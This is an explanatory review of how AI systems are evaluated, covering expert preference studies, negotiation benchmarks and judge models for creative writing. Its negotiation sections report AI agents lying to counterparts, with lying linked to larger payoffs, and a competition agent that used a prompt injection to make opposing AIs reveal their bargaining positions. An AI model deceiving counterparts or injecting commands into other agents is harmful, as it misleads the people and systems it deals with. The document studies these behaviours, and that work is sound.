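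Comparison measures what experts prefer, and experts may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality. The best legal evidence is *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), from the Stanford laboratory that also worked on *JUDGMENTBENCH*. Sixteen American contracts professors wrote answers to 40 questions that students might ask in office hours, and two Google systems from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then compared answers in pairs, without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student.

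They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems. In comparisons between an AI answer and a professor's, the AI answer won about 75% of the time. Every professor chose the AI answers more often than not, and the lowest rate was 56%. The professors also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, though the share flagged ranged from 1% to 40% depending on the colleague. The flags provide some absolute judgement of each answer, which a preference between two answers does not.

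Stanford Law School's headline, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, is broader than the experiment supports. The professors had about three minutes per answer, were asked not to do research and could imagine a line of students waiting. The study therefore compares AI systems with professors' quick replies, which is a fair test of office hours but not of legal ability. As Salinas and colleagues acknowledge, it didn't measure whether students learned more from the preferred answers. The 16 professors also volunteered from a pool of 60, and more of them taught at top-ranked schools.

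Length explains part of the preference. It was the strongest predictor of which answer won among the seven text features the researchers measured, and an answer one standard deviation longer had nearly twice the odds of winning. The researchers had told the AI systems to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question required it. The 50-to-108 range came from the middle half of the professors' sample answers, so about a quarter of those samples were under 50 words. The overall range matched, but a human answer could still lose to a much longer one.

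Answers that were easier to read, or that used more questions and other teaching devices, won less often. These are only correlations, and some answers may be harder to read because they are more exact. But the professors were choosing answers for first-year students, who might have preferred the easier ones.

The AI answers won more often than their length and measured style predicted. Salinas and colleagues infer that content plausibly accounts for the rest of the advantage, but features of style that they didn't measure could also explain it. For example, the AI answers may have read more smoothly because nobody had to type them in three minutes.

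The researchers also argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard. Their evidence is that professors who saw the same pair agreed more often than the lowest rate compatible with Gemini's share of wins. A stricter test is to compare their agreement with what chance would produce. Two professors who each chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time at random would agree on about 64% of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). Actual agreement was about 65% for hypothetical cases and for questions of doctrine, 68% for questions on particular cases or statutes, and 77% for policy questions. Only the figure for policy questions is well above chance. Another of the researchers' analyses provides better evidence, because it found that a professor was more likely to choose a human answer if other professors had favoured it too. The professors therefore did share a standard to some extent, but less than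 the researchers' first test suggests.

To rank more systems, Salinas and colleagues used Llama-4 Maverick as a judge model. It agreed with the professors' majority verdict about as often as the most typical professor did. It then ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and the human instructors last. The agreement is limited evidence that the judge can assess quality, because a judge that always picked the AI answer would also have agreed with most majority verdicts when an AI system was compared with a professor.

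### Polish and format in professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies expert comparison to much longer work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work that takes an expert seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the occupation compared AI work with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour, against two minutes in *JUDGMENTBENCH* and about 45 seconds in the Stanford study's tests, so these experts had time to check the work as well as react to it.

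The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December, and the best model later reached roughly 74%, counting ties. The tasks remain in use. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60, though turn counts measure efficiency rather than quality.

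Even with an hour for each comparison, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. A grading model that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time. If wins and losses are about equal and ties are rare, chance agreement is about 50%, so the model scored 16 points above chance, roughly three quarters of the experts' 21. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked the experts to justify their choices, and the answers show how much presentation mattered. Claude Opus 4.1 came first largely because of its document formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, including stray black squares in more than half of its PDF files. When the researchers told it to check its work and inspect the finished pages, the squares disappeared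 and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The new prompt also asked for correct content, so better formatting may not explain the whole rise.

Format is part of the quality of a client presentation, so an expert is right to reject one with black squares in it. Accuracy matters far more in a memo that another lawyer will check and rewrite, and there the ranking of the two models could be reversed. Presentation also weakened the blinding, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself. The Stanford researchers lightly standardised the typography of all their answers before anyone judged them. An evaluator could go further by having experts compare the same drafts twice, once as delivered and once in identical plain text. Some verdicts would change in any repeat comparison, but the share that changed beyond that would measure how much format had contributed.

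## How far can a negotiation be scored by its outcome, and what is left to a judge?

A legal memo has no score until somebody judges it, but a negotiation ends with a contract or without one. If the evaluator knows what every possible contract is worth to both sides, a program can calculate how well each negotiator did, and no grader has to read the transcript. But the result doesn't show whether the negotiator was honest or how the other side felt about it.

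### One sale and its pie

Suppose a woman wants to buy a used desk. She could buy another one elsewhere for $85, but this one is worth $15 more to her. The other desk is her *BATNA*, her best alternative if she makes no deal. Her *reservation value* is therefore $100, the price at which the two desks are equally good for her. The seller has another offer of $60, so he won't take less. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both better off than walking away, and negotiation researchers call this range the *zone of possible agreement*.

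They settle at $75. The buyer's *surplus*, meaning what she gains over her alternative, is $100 − $75 = $25, and the seller's is $75 − $60 = $15. The two surpluses add up to a pie of $40, and the buyer gets 62.5% of it. A different price would change the shares but not the size of the pie. Getting a larger share is called *value claiming*.

*Value creation* means enlarging the pie, and it usually requires more than one issue. Suppose the seller owns a van and could deliver the desk at a cost of $4, saving the buyer $14 in van hire. Delivery would increase the pie from $40 to $50. At a price of $85, the buyer's surplus is 100 + 14 − 85 = $29 and the seller's is 85 − 60 − 4 = $21, so both do better than before. The first deal captured only 40/50, or 80%, of the available value. But the buyer's share fell from 62.5% to 58%, so an evaluator who looked only at shares would conclude that she negotiated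 worse.

### Why the deal rate misleads

The easiest outcome to measure is how often an agent reaches agreement. Suppose one agent closes 98% of possible deals and gets 40% of the surplus from them. It captures 0.98 × 0.40, or about 39%, of the available surplus. A tougher agent that closes 90% of possible deals and gets 55% of the surplus from them captures 49.5%, even though it loses five times as many deals.

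Tough bargaining doesn't always lead to fewer deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 price negotiations among five leading models. The model with the largest share of the surplus also had the highest deal rate. It opened far from its own limit and conceded gradually. The most accommodating model did worst on both measures when it was buying.

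The deal rate also counts harmful agreements as successes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations. But the least capable group accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable.

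A negotiation's score can also depend on how long it takes. Liang and Xu's models captured 95.4% of the possible surplus if delay doesn't reduce a deal's value. They took about three rounds on average, while economic theory predicts 1.25. If each extra round does reduce the deal's value, the delay destroys 21% to 34% of the possible surplus. Software agents can finish a round in seconds, so Liang and Xu treat this loss as a stress test rather than an estimate. An evaluator still has to decide how much value a deal loses with each round, and that decision changes the score.

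### A counterpart whose limits the evaluator knows

TERMS-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026, uses a simulated counterpart instead of another language model to avoid crediting an agent for a weak opponent. The evaluator knows the counterpart's reservation price, its urgency to reach a deal and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent has to infer these from the counterpart's offers and messages.

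Fixed formulas, with some randomness, determine what the counterpart offers and when it accepts or walks away. If the desk seller had last asked for $90 and his formula gave a concession of 20%, his next price would be about 90 − 0.2 × (90 − 60) = $84. Urgent and conciliatory counterparts concede more, and aggressive ones less. GPT-5.2 writes the messages but can't change the decisions behind them.

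Every agent played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In 600 of them, no deal could benefit both sides. For the other 1,200, the main score is *surplus efficiency*, the agreement rate multiplied by the agent's average share of the surplus in the deals it reached.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Share when agreed | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
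| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
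| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Simple rule, no language model | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Doubao closed the most deals but came twelfth of 13. GLM-5.1 closed fewer deals than any other model except GPT-4o-mini but came second, too close to first place to tell them apart. The simple rule moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It beat GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that the researchers included for comparison. The other models were recent in May, but the leading companies have since released stronger ones.

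Only one agent, Qwen3.6-Plus, agreed when it should have walked away, and it did so once in 600 negotiations. This part of the test therefore no longer separates good agents from better ones.

A low score doesn't show what went wrong, so Zhang and colleagues reran some agents on the same negotiations with extra information. In one version, they gave the agent the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden characteristics, based on the negotiation so far. In another, they revealed the characteristics themselves. They also computed a reference policy that plays close to optimally against the simulator.

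Suppose an agent earns $20 on average unaided, $22 with the probabilities and $27 with the truth, while the reference policy earns $30. The gap of $10 then has three parts:

- *Inference* accounts for $2, because the agent drew poor conclusions from the evidence it had.
- *Uncertainty* accounts for $5, because the evidence didn't settle what the counterpart was like.
- *Control* accounts for $3, because the agent knew the truth and still bargained badly.

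Claude Opus 4.6's gap divided in roughly these proportions (18%, 53% and 29%). For GPT-4o-mini, control made up 98% of a much larger gap, so better information about the counterpart would hardly have helped it. Uncertainty was the largest part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20. A large uncertainty share isn't clearly a failing, because it measures the value of facts that real negotiators rarely get. Claude Opus 4.7 earned more than the reference policy once it knew the counterpart's characteristics, so the policy isn't a true upper limit.

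The simulator also showed that agents can misuse true information. Some counterparts sent messages that truthfully hinted at their stance, while others followed similar pricing rules but sent uninformative messages. All 13 agents captured less surplus when they got the hints, by up to 6.3 percentage points, though for four the difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the agents to concede too much. An evaluator who saw only final prices from one kind of counterpart would have missed this effect.

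When the researchers replaced the invented prices with Amazon price histories for 831 products, the ranking of 11 agents stayed much the same (a rank correlation of .90). But the counterpart still followed the same formulas, so the benchmark measures skill at haggling over a single price against one simulator. Zhang and colleagues say that tests with people and tests covering several issues are still needed.

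### Business-school cases and trained students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed mainly at Yale University, adapts cases from MBA negotiation courses. Two parties exchange up to six rounds of messages, and formulas convert the final contract into payoffs. Some cases concern only a price, while others, such as a job offer with seven issues, leave room to create value.

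To measure value creation, the researchers had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer and calculated the combined value of the deal as a share of the maximum possible. Pairs of GPT-5 reached 96% on average, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80%. Twenty-three pairs of business students averaged 87%. The researchers then added software that made the models track the other side's interests and plan each round. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90%, and the models no longer did significantly worse than the students.

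To rank 13 models on value claiming, the researchers had them negotiate against each other and extended the Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins and losses into strengths. A simple win would treat a 51% share of the pie like a 95% share, so their version predicts the share itself:

expected share of *i* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ + *f* + *r*)))

Here θᵢ and θⱼ are the two models' strengths, *f* adjusts for who spoke first, and *r* adjusts for any advantage that the case gives to one role. The actual shares vary around this prediction, more in some cases than in others. If two agents always split the pie like the desk buyer and seller, and neither speaking first nor role mattered, the gap between their strengths would be ln(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51. Because the program fits all the negotiations together, the order in which they took place doesn't affect the ranking, whereas it would under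 the Elo system used in chess.

The ranking leaves out how often each model reached a deal and how large the pie was, so the researchers had to report both separately. Without a deal there is no pie to share, and deal rates ranged from 79% to 97%. An agent that enlarged the pie by proposing to deliver the desk could earn more money and still rank lower, because the ranking is based on its share.

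GPT-5 clearly led when price was the only issue and the models had no planning software. In cases with several issues, the leading models were too close to separate. GPT-5 then negotiated with students who had just completed a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, after the students had received extra coaching on such cases, it took 46.2%, which isn't significantly different from half.

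Some of GPT-5's advantage in the property negotiations may come from its role, because it was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers. In the job negotiations, the researchers assigned roles at random, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a big difference between GPT-5 and the students, but not a small one. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators, but all the students in their own study came from one school.

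### When the ranking depends on the set-up

Exact payoffs don't guarantee a meaningful comparison between models. Scoreable Games, a benchmark from 2024, has six parties negotiate five issues in a construction project. Each party has a private score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. A deal succeeds if at least five parties, including the two with a veto, reach their minimum. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues reran the benchmark with more models in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) and concluded that it doesn't support a clear comparison between models.

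The main evidence is that the ranking changed from game to game. In the basic game, Mistral Small reached an acceptable deal in 80% of runs and GPT-4o mini in 55%. In another game, GPT-4o mini again reached 55% and Mistral Small never succeeded, so a developer could make either model look better by choosing the game. Each game had only 20 runs, so small differences mean little, but chance can't explain Mistral Small's fall from 80% to zero.

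The researchers also tried 16 versions of the instructions that told the agents what to think about. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. The researchers warn that a different version could reverse a comparison between models, but Qwen had the higher success rate under all 16. When a deal had to satisfy all six parties, however, GPT-4o mini did at least as well as Qwen under every version. Which of the two negotiates better therefore depends on whether the purpose of the negotiation allows for one dissatisfied party.

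They also found errors in the scoring program. If the lead party failed to make a valid final proposal, the program counted its last valid one, which inflated the success rates. The original study had also used GPT-4 as a judge to detect agents that revealed their private scores. In the reproduction, most such leaks happened because an agent left out a formatting marker and the program then published the agent's private notes. A judge reading the conversation would see a leak but couldn't tell that the software had caused it.

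Other bargaining scores also depend on the software that prompts the model and reads its output. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks and success criteria of several agent benchmarks but replaced the software that prompts the model and handles its commands with one common version. Llama 3.1 70B's score on a bargaining task fell by 33.7 points after the switch. In PieArena, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid record of the outcome in only 68% and 62% of cases, often because they added comments after the structured contract. Bergemann and colleagues reduced this kind of problem by giving agents separate commands for binding offers and for messages, so that a price mentioned in conversation can't count as an offer.

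A model's results can also depend on its role and its opponent. When Liang and Xu paired the top models of different companies, Google's got 67% of the surplus as buyer and 48% as seller, while Alibaba's got only 27% as seller. When both models came from the same company, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A single strength score would hide these differences, and a company that wants an agent to buy supplies needs to see the agent's results as a buyer.

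### Counting lies and rating reputations

Suppose the desk buyer got her price of $75 by inventing a rival seller asking $70. Her payoff is still $25. PieArena had judge models read the transcripts to find out how agents got their results.

One judge counted lies, using both sides' private instructions to check an agent's statements against the facts. It had to count invented facts and false statements about the agent's own situation or the rules, and ignore opinions, arithmetic mistakes and vague remarks such as "budget is tight". Another judge rated each negotiator's integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct from 0 to 100, and the average became the reputation score. This judge saw only the conversation and the parties' roles, so a well-hidden lie would not lower the score, just as it would not hurt the negotiator's reputation with a real counterpart.

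To choose these judges, the researchers had eight models score the same negotiations for lies and reputation. The models' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was only .33 for lies and .53 for reputation. Two people also scored 96 transcripts independently. The correlation between them was .64 for lie counts and .76 for reputation scores. The table shows how closely each judge model followed the average of the two people.

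| Judge model | Correlation on lies | Correlation on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .76 | .66 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | .72 | .55 |
| GPT-5.2 | .72 | .73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .56 | .67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .53 | .54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .25 | .69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .21 | .60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | .21 | .61 |

The researchers attribute the low alphas to a subjective task on which experts can reasonably differ. This explanation fits the reputation scores better than the lie counts, because the lie judges had a definition and the relevant facts, yet agreed less than the reputation judges. For three of the eight models, lie counts barely tracked the human counts. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of those three, but it was second best on reputation.

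The researchers used GPT-5 to count lies and GPT-5.2 to rate reputation because each correlated best with the human raters on that task. If two people's lie counts correlate at .64, a third person's should correlate with their average at about .71, so GPT-5's .76 is as good as one could expect from another person. For reputation, the same calculation gives .81, and GPT-5.2 reached only .73. The correlations for both models may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of eight judges on the same transcripts. A correlation also doesn't show whether a judge finds too many lies overall, so the published rates are more reliable for comparing negotiators than for measuring how much each one lied.

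The researchers also tested whether judges favour models from their own company, by comparing each judge's scores with the other judges' scores for the same side of the same negotiation. The Grok judge counted 0.078 fewer lies per message for Grok models than the other judges did, and the Claude judge counted 0.034 fewer for Claude models. The GPT judges counted 0.063 more for GPT models, and the Gemini judge showed no clear bias. On reputation, the GPT and Gemini judges rated their own families about one point higher out of 100, and the Claude judge rated its own about one point lower. When the researchers removed all same-family scores, no model moved more than two places.

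They call these effects small, which is fair for a ranking based on all eight judges, but 0.078 is a lot for a single judge. GPT-5 counted about 11 lies per 100 messages for Grok 4, 34 for GPT-5.2 and 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. A Grok judge's leniency would have been large compared with Grok 4's 11. Favouritism can't explain Grok 4's low rate, because the judge was an OpenAI model. But GPT judges are harsher on GPT models, so GPT-5.2's rate may be somewhat too high.

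Lying was associated with better results. When an agent lied one standard deviation more than its opponent, its share of the pie was 1.9 percentage points larger on average. When its reputation was one standard deviation better, its share was 1.8 points smaller. These differences are modest, and they don't prove that lying improves results. The reputation judge was also instructed to mark down ultimatums and one-sided demands, which are common ways to claim value, so part of the link between a better reputation and a smaller share may come from how reputation was defined. Still, a leaderboard based only on payoffs would not penalize dishonesty, and developers who trained agents on those payoffs might make them less honest.

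Agents often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 23 lies per 100 messages in the cases with several issues and 50 in the price-only case. The researchers suggest that a party arguing only over price relies more on claims nobody can check, such as its costs or another quote. Evaluations that cover only haggling may therefore overstate how much an agent would lie in a contract negotiation.

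### How the other side feels about the deal

Negotiation researchers also measure subjective value, which is how satisfied people are with a deal and the way they reached it. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) measured it in a competition run from MIT, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which met in 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, a rental and a job. After each negotiation, the AI counterpart rated the experience.

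In a separate check, these AI ratings correlated with people's ratings at .576. The researchers call this correlation strong and infer that their findings extend to people. The AI ratings account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings, which makes them useful for comparing agents over thousands of negotiations but too imprecise to show whether a particular supplier left angry.

The agent that claimed the most value in the competition ranked in the bottom 4% of all agents on its counterparts' satisfaction, which shows why the ratings were worth collecting in addition to payoffs. Its instructions combined a well-known bargaining question ("how am I supposed to do that?") with a *prompt injection*, a hidden command that made the other AI reveal its bargaining position, so part of its success came from hacking its opponents. Another agent, which prepared each negotiation step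 by step, ranked in the top 10% on value creation, value claiming and satisfaction.

Warm agents, whose instructions emphasised friendliness and empathy, earned more points overall because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer points than cold agents when the researchers counted only completed deals. Even this finding about payoffs depends partly on a judge model, because GPT-4.5 scored every agent's instructions for warmth and one of the researchers checked only a sample of those scores.

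Satisfaction can't replace payoffs as a measure, because people may not notice a bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Four versions of the market ran at once, and in two of them, each employee was randomly assigned either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these two markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

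### Picking the better negotiator

An evaluator can show somebody two negotiations and ask which one the agent handled better, instead of measuring payoff, honesty and satisfaction separately. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 180 online workers did this for pairs of dialogues between AI buyers and sellers. The buyer's profit predicted their choices only moderately well, scoring .68 on a scale where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose to .80 for a measure that combined profit with how far the buyer had moved the seller from the opening price and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer had wanted.

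The match with the buyer's wishes is a real part of quality that profit leaves out. Movement from the opening price is a more doubtful measure. It divides the reduction the buyer achieved by the largest reduction possible. If the desk seller's minimum is $60 and he opens at $110, a final price of $75 scores (110 − 75)/(110 − 60) = 70%. If he opens at $150, the same final price scores 83%. The buyer pays the same price for the same desk, but her score is higher because the seller asked for more at the start. Observers may well be impressed by large concessions, and a measure fitted to their choices will then reward large concessions too.

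A judge model that picks the better negotiator could be swayed in the same way. If it sees only the transcript, it also lacks the two sides' limits. The buyer got most of the pie if the desk seller would have gone down to $60, but less than a third of it if the seller would have gone down to $20. The judge has to guess the limit from how the parties talk, and a confident tone may influence the guess. Giving it both sides' private instructions would help, but a program that has the limits can calculate the shares without a judge. In a simulation, the judge is more useful for assessing what the payoff doesn't measure, such as whether the agent lied.

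### Where the client's numbers come from

Even an exact payoff assumes that somebody has correctly written down the client's interests as numbers. TERMS-Bench uses a single price limit. PieArena uses a formula covering salary, start date, location and other terms, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are often ambiguous or depend on context.

Suppose a job candidate's formula gives one point for every $1,000 of salary and five points for each day a week working from home. An agent that gives up one of those days for another $6,000 gains a point. If the candidate would have paid $10,000 to keep that day, the agent has left her $4,000 worse off despite the higher score.

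In Project Deal, the numbers came from interviews of less than ten minutes, in which Claude asked employees what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then traded without checking back with them. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The purchase may have been a success if it is scored against what the agent knew.

The numbers a client gives an agent can matter more than the agent's capability. Liang and Xu told their agents how much each side would lose from delay. This patience setting accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided, and the models' capability accounted for only part of the other 10%. The breakdown excludes the effect of the model's developer, which was also large. A client that overstates its urgency in the instructions may therefore get a poor deal even if its agent is an excellent negotiator.

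An evaluator can recalculate every agent's score with several plausible versions of the client's formula and see whether the ranking changes. This shows how much the ranking depends on the numbers in the formula, but not which version is right. TERMS-Bench and PieArena give the agent its numbers at the start, so neither tests whether it could have learned them by asking the client.

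## Can judge models recognise good creative writing?

A short story has no payoff to calculate, as a negotiated deal does, so readers or judge models have to score it. Judge models' ratings agree moderately well with people's on some qualities, such as how detailed a text is, but poorly on surprise, emotion and appeal. Most of the evidence comes from texts of a few hundred words or less, and nearly all the judge models tested on literary writing are now old.

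### What "creative" means

Most researchers define creativity as novelty combined with value. A page of random words is new but worthless, and a competent retelling of Cinderella may give pleasure without being new. The philosopher Margaret Boden adds that a creative idea should be surprising. All three qualities depend partly on the reader, since a story in which the detective turns out to be the murderer is fresh only to someone who hasn't seen that twist before.

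Since 1966, psychologists have measured creativity with the Torrance tests, which ask people to produce ideas. The tests distinguish *fluency* (how many ideas someone has), *flexibility* (how varied they are), *originality* (how rare they are) and *elaboration* (how much detail they contain). These terms change meaning when researchers apply them to finished texts. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) counted a sentence as fluent if it was grammatical and natural. *CLIN* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and a colleague, used texts from the same collection but defined fluency as the variety of ideas. A judge model's success at rating "fluency" in one study is therefore weak evidence that it would succeed in the other.

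Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues adapted the Torrance dimensions to short stories in *Art or Artifice?* (2023), an early test of both AI writers and AI judges. The models' stories did much worse than professional writers' stories, and when models acted as judges, they agreed only weakly with the human experts on several dimensions. Those models are long out of date, but many later studies borrowed the approach.

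### Leaderboards for creative writing

According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, the leaderboard EQ-Bench Creative Writing has AI systems answer each of 32 prompts three times. The prompts test things models find hard, such as humour, romance and keeping track of where characters are. A judge model scores the texts with a rubric and also compares them in pairs to produce an Elo rating.

EVY (2026), a company that sells a writing assistant, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led in April 2026 with a rating of 2216, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1991. On the usual Elo scale, a 192-point lead means the judge would prefer Opus 4.7's text to GPT-5.5's about 75% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released newer models. Readers should check which kind of score a website shows, because LLM Stats ranks Elo ratings and percentages in a single list.

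WritingBench, another leaderboard that uses a judge model, covers a broad range of professional and functional writing, so its scores are less relevant to fiction. Both leaderboards assume that the judge is reliable. A gap of 192 points is good evidence that the judge rates one system's stories higher, but only a comparison with readers' ratings can show whether readers agree.

### Eleven qualities in 200 stories

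*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared human and model ratings of 200 stories. People had posted 100 of them on Reddit in response to writing prompts, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the other 100 for different prompts. A group of 115 people, from professors to readers with no academic background, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities without knowing who had written them. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, also rated them, judging each quality in a separate call so that a high mark for smooth prose wouldn't affect its mark for originality.

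On the human stories, the judge's ratings agreed most with readers' on elaboration (rank correlation .31), followed by creativity (.23), with almost no agreement on surprise (.01). The judge's creativity ratings also seemed to measure something different from the readers'. Readers' creativity ratings correlated mainly with novelty, originality, surprise and value, while the judge's correlated most with elaboration and not at all with surprise.

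Part of the problem was that the judge scored almost everything highly. It gave all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity and took off only about ten points in total across the 100 human stories. Readers rated the two groups about the same, giving the AI stories 3.27 on average and the human ones 3.16. For six of the 11 qualities, the judge gave every AI story a 5, so its scores could not have ranked the five models on those qualities. Tutone and colleagues call the judge's higher scores for AI stories a self-preference bias, but Llama had written none of the stories, so its scores must have favoured something that the other companies' models have in common.

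The low correlations partly reflect how the researchers measured them. They used Kendall's tau, which usually gives smaller numbers than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation for the same data. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the two are related by

*r* = sin(π × τ / 2)

A tau of .31 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about .47, and a tau of .23 to about .35. The conversion is rough here because the judge's scores bunch at the top of the scale.

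The human ratings were noisy too, since each story had only about 2.2 of them. If a single reader's rating has a reliability of .30, the average of 2.2 readers has a reliability of about .49, by the formula used earlier for law professors. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with that average at only about .70. Noise can't explain the result for surprise, though, unless the readers hardly agreed about what was surprising.

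Translation may also have affected the results. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian or English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, which may have made their style less distinctive. If the judge read the English versions, it and many of the readers rated different texts.

### Film plots and a strict pass mark

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested whether a judge could tell creative plots from uncreative ones. They labelled 150 human-written plots creative and 150 plots by language models uncreative, because earlier research had found the models' plots less varied and more poorly paced. To check the labels in this and two other collections, they showed annotators pairs of texts, and the annotators picked the one labelled creative 73% of the time.

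The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could rank the plots fairly well, even though it classified only 51% of them correctly, barely better than chance. Its accuracy was low because a plot counted as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 plots passed, all written by people. The judge's scores averaged 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the models'. Given how widely the scores varied, it would rate a random human plot above a random model plot about 76% of the time, which is close to the annotators' 73%.

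Even the 76% may not measure the ability to recognise creativity. The labels only recorded whether a human or a model wrote each plot, so a judge could do well by recognising stock phrases. For example, the models' plots repeatedly used sentences in which someone's life or journey "takes a turn" when something happens. But this judge preferred the human plots, so judges don't always favour machine writing.

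Lu and colleagues also had judges score the introductions of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The judge's scores for the papers' contribution correlated with the reviewers' scores at only .159, and the highest correlation for any judge was .234, for GPT-4o. The task was unusually hard because the reviewers could read the whole paper, and because the researchers had matched accepted and rejected papers for soundness and presentation, so the papers differed mainly in their ideas.

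The judges were also unstable. When a judge evaluated the same text three times, its results were consistent in only 40% of cases. In a test with solutions to practical problems, the researchers asked whether each solution was conventional, then whether it was unconventional. About 20% of the second verdicts contradicted the first.

### Love and longing in a sentence

The two Persian studies used very short texts, often a single sentence on love, longing, friendship, hope or despair. Ordinary people wrote 100 of them and GPT-3.5 wrote the other 100. Tourajmehr and colleagues had two people rate all 200 and compared their average with the ratings of two judge models. The researchers report "strong agreement" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its intraclass correlations with the human average ranged from .39 to .69, which is moderate at best. GPT-4o's correlation was .67 on one quality and −.26 on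 another.

Claude looks even weaker when compared with the two annotators. Averaged over the four Torrance dimensions, they agreed with each other at .56 on the human texts and .73 on GPT-3.5's. A third annotator would have agreed with their average at about .63 and .79. Claude reached .52 and .56, so it fell further behind on the AI-written texts, the only kind the researchers then used it to grade. The judge in the German law benchmark BenGER had the same weakness.

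Modarres and colleagues had five people rate the same kind of texts and tested seven judge models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the seven judges' average rank correlation with the human ratings.

| Quality | Human-written texts | AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | .40 | .40 |
| Fluency | .30 | .36 |
| Elaboration | .35 | .33 |
| Creativity overall | .34 | .20 |
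| Emotion | .20 | .09 |
| Attractiveness | .07 | .07 |

The judges' scores had almost no relation to how attractive people found the texts. The researchers tried giving the judges examples with human scores, taking a majority vote of three judges, and letting three judges debate and revise their scores. None of these reliably helped.

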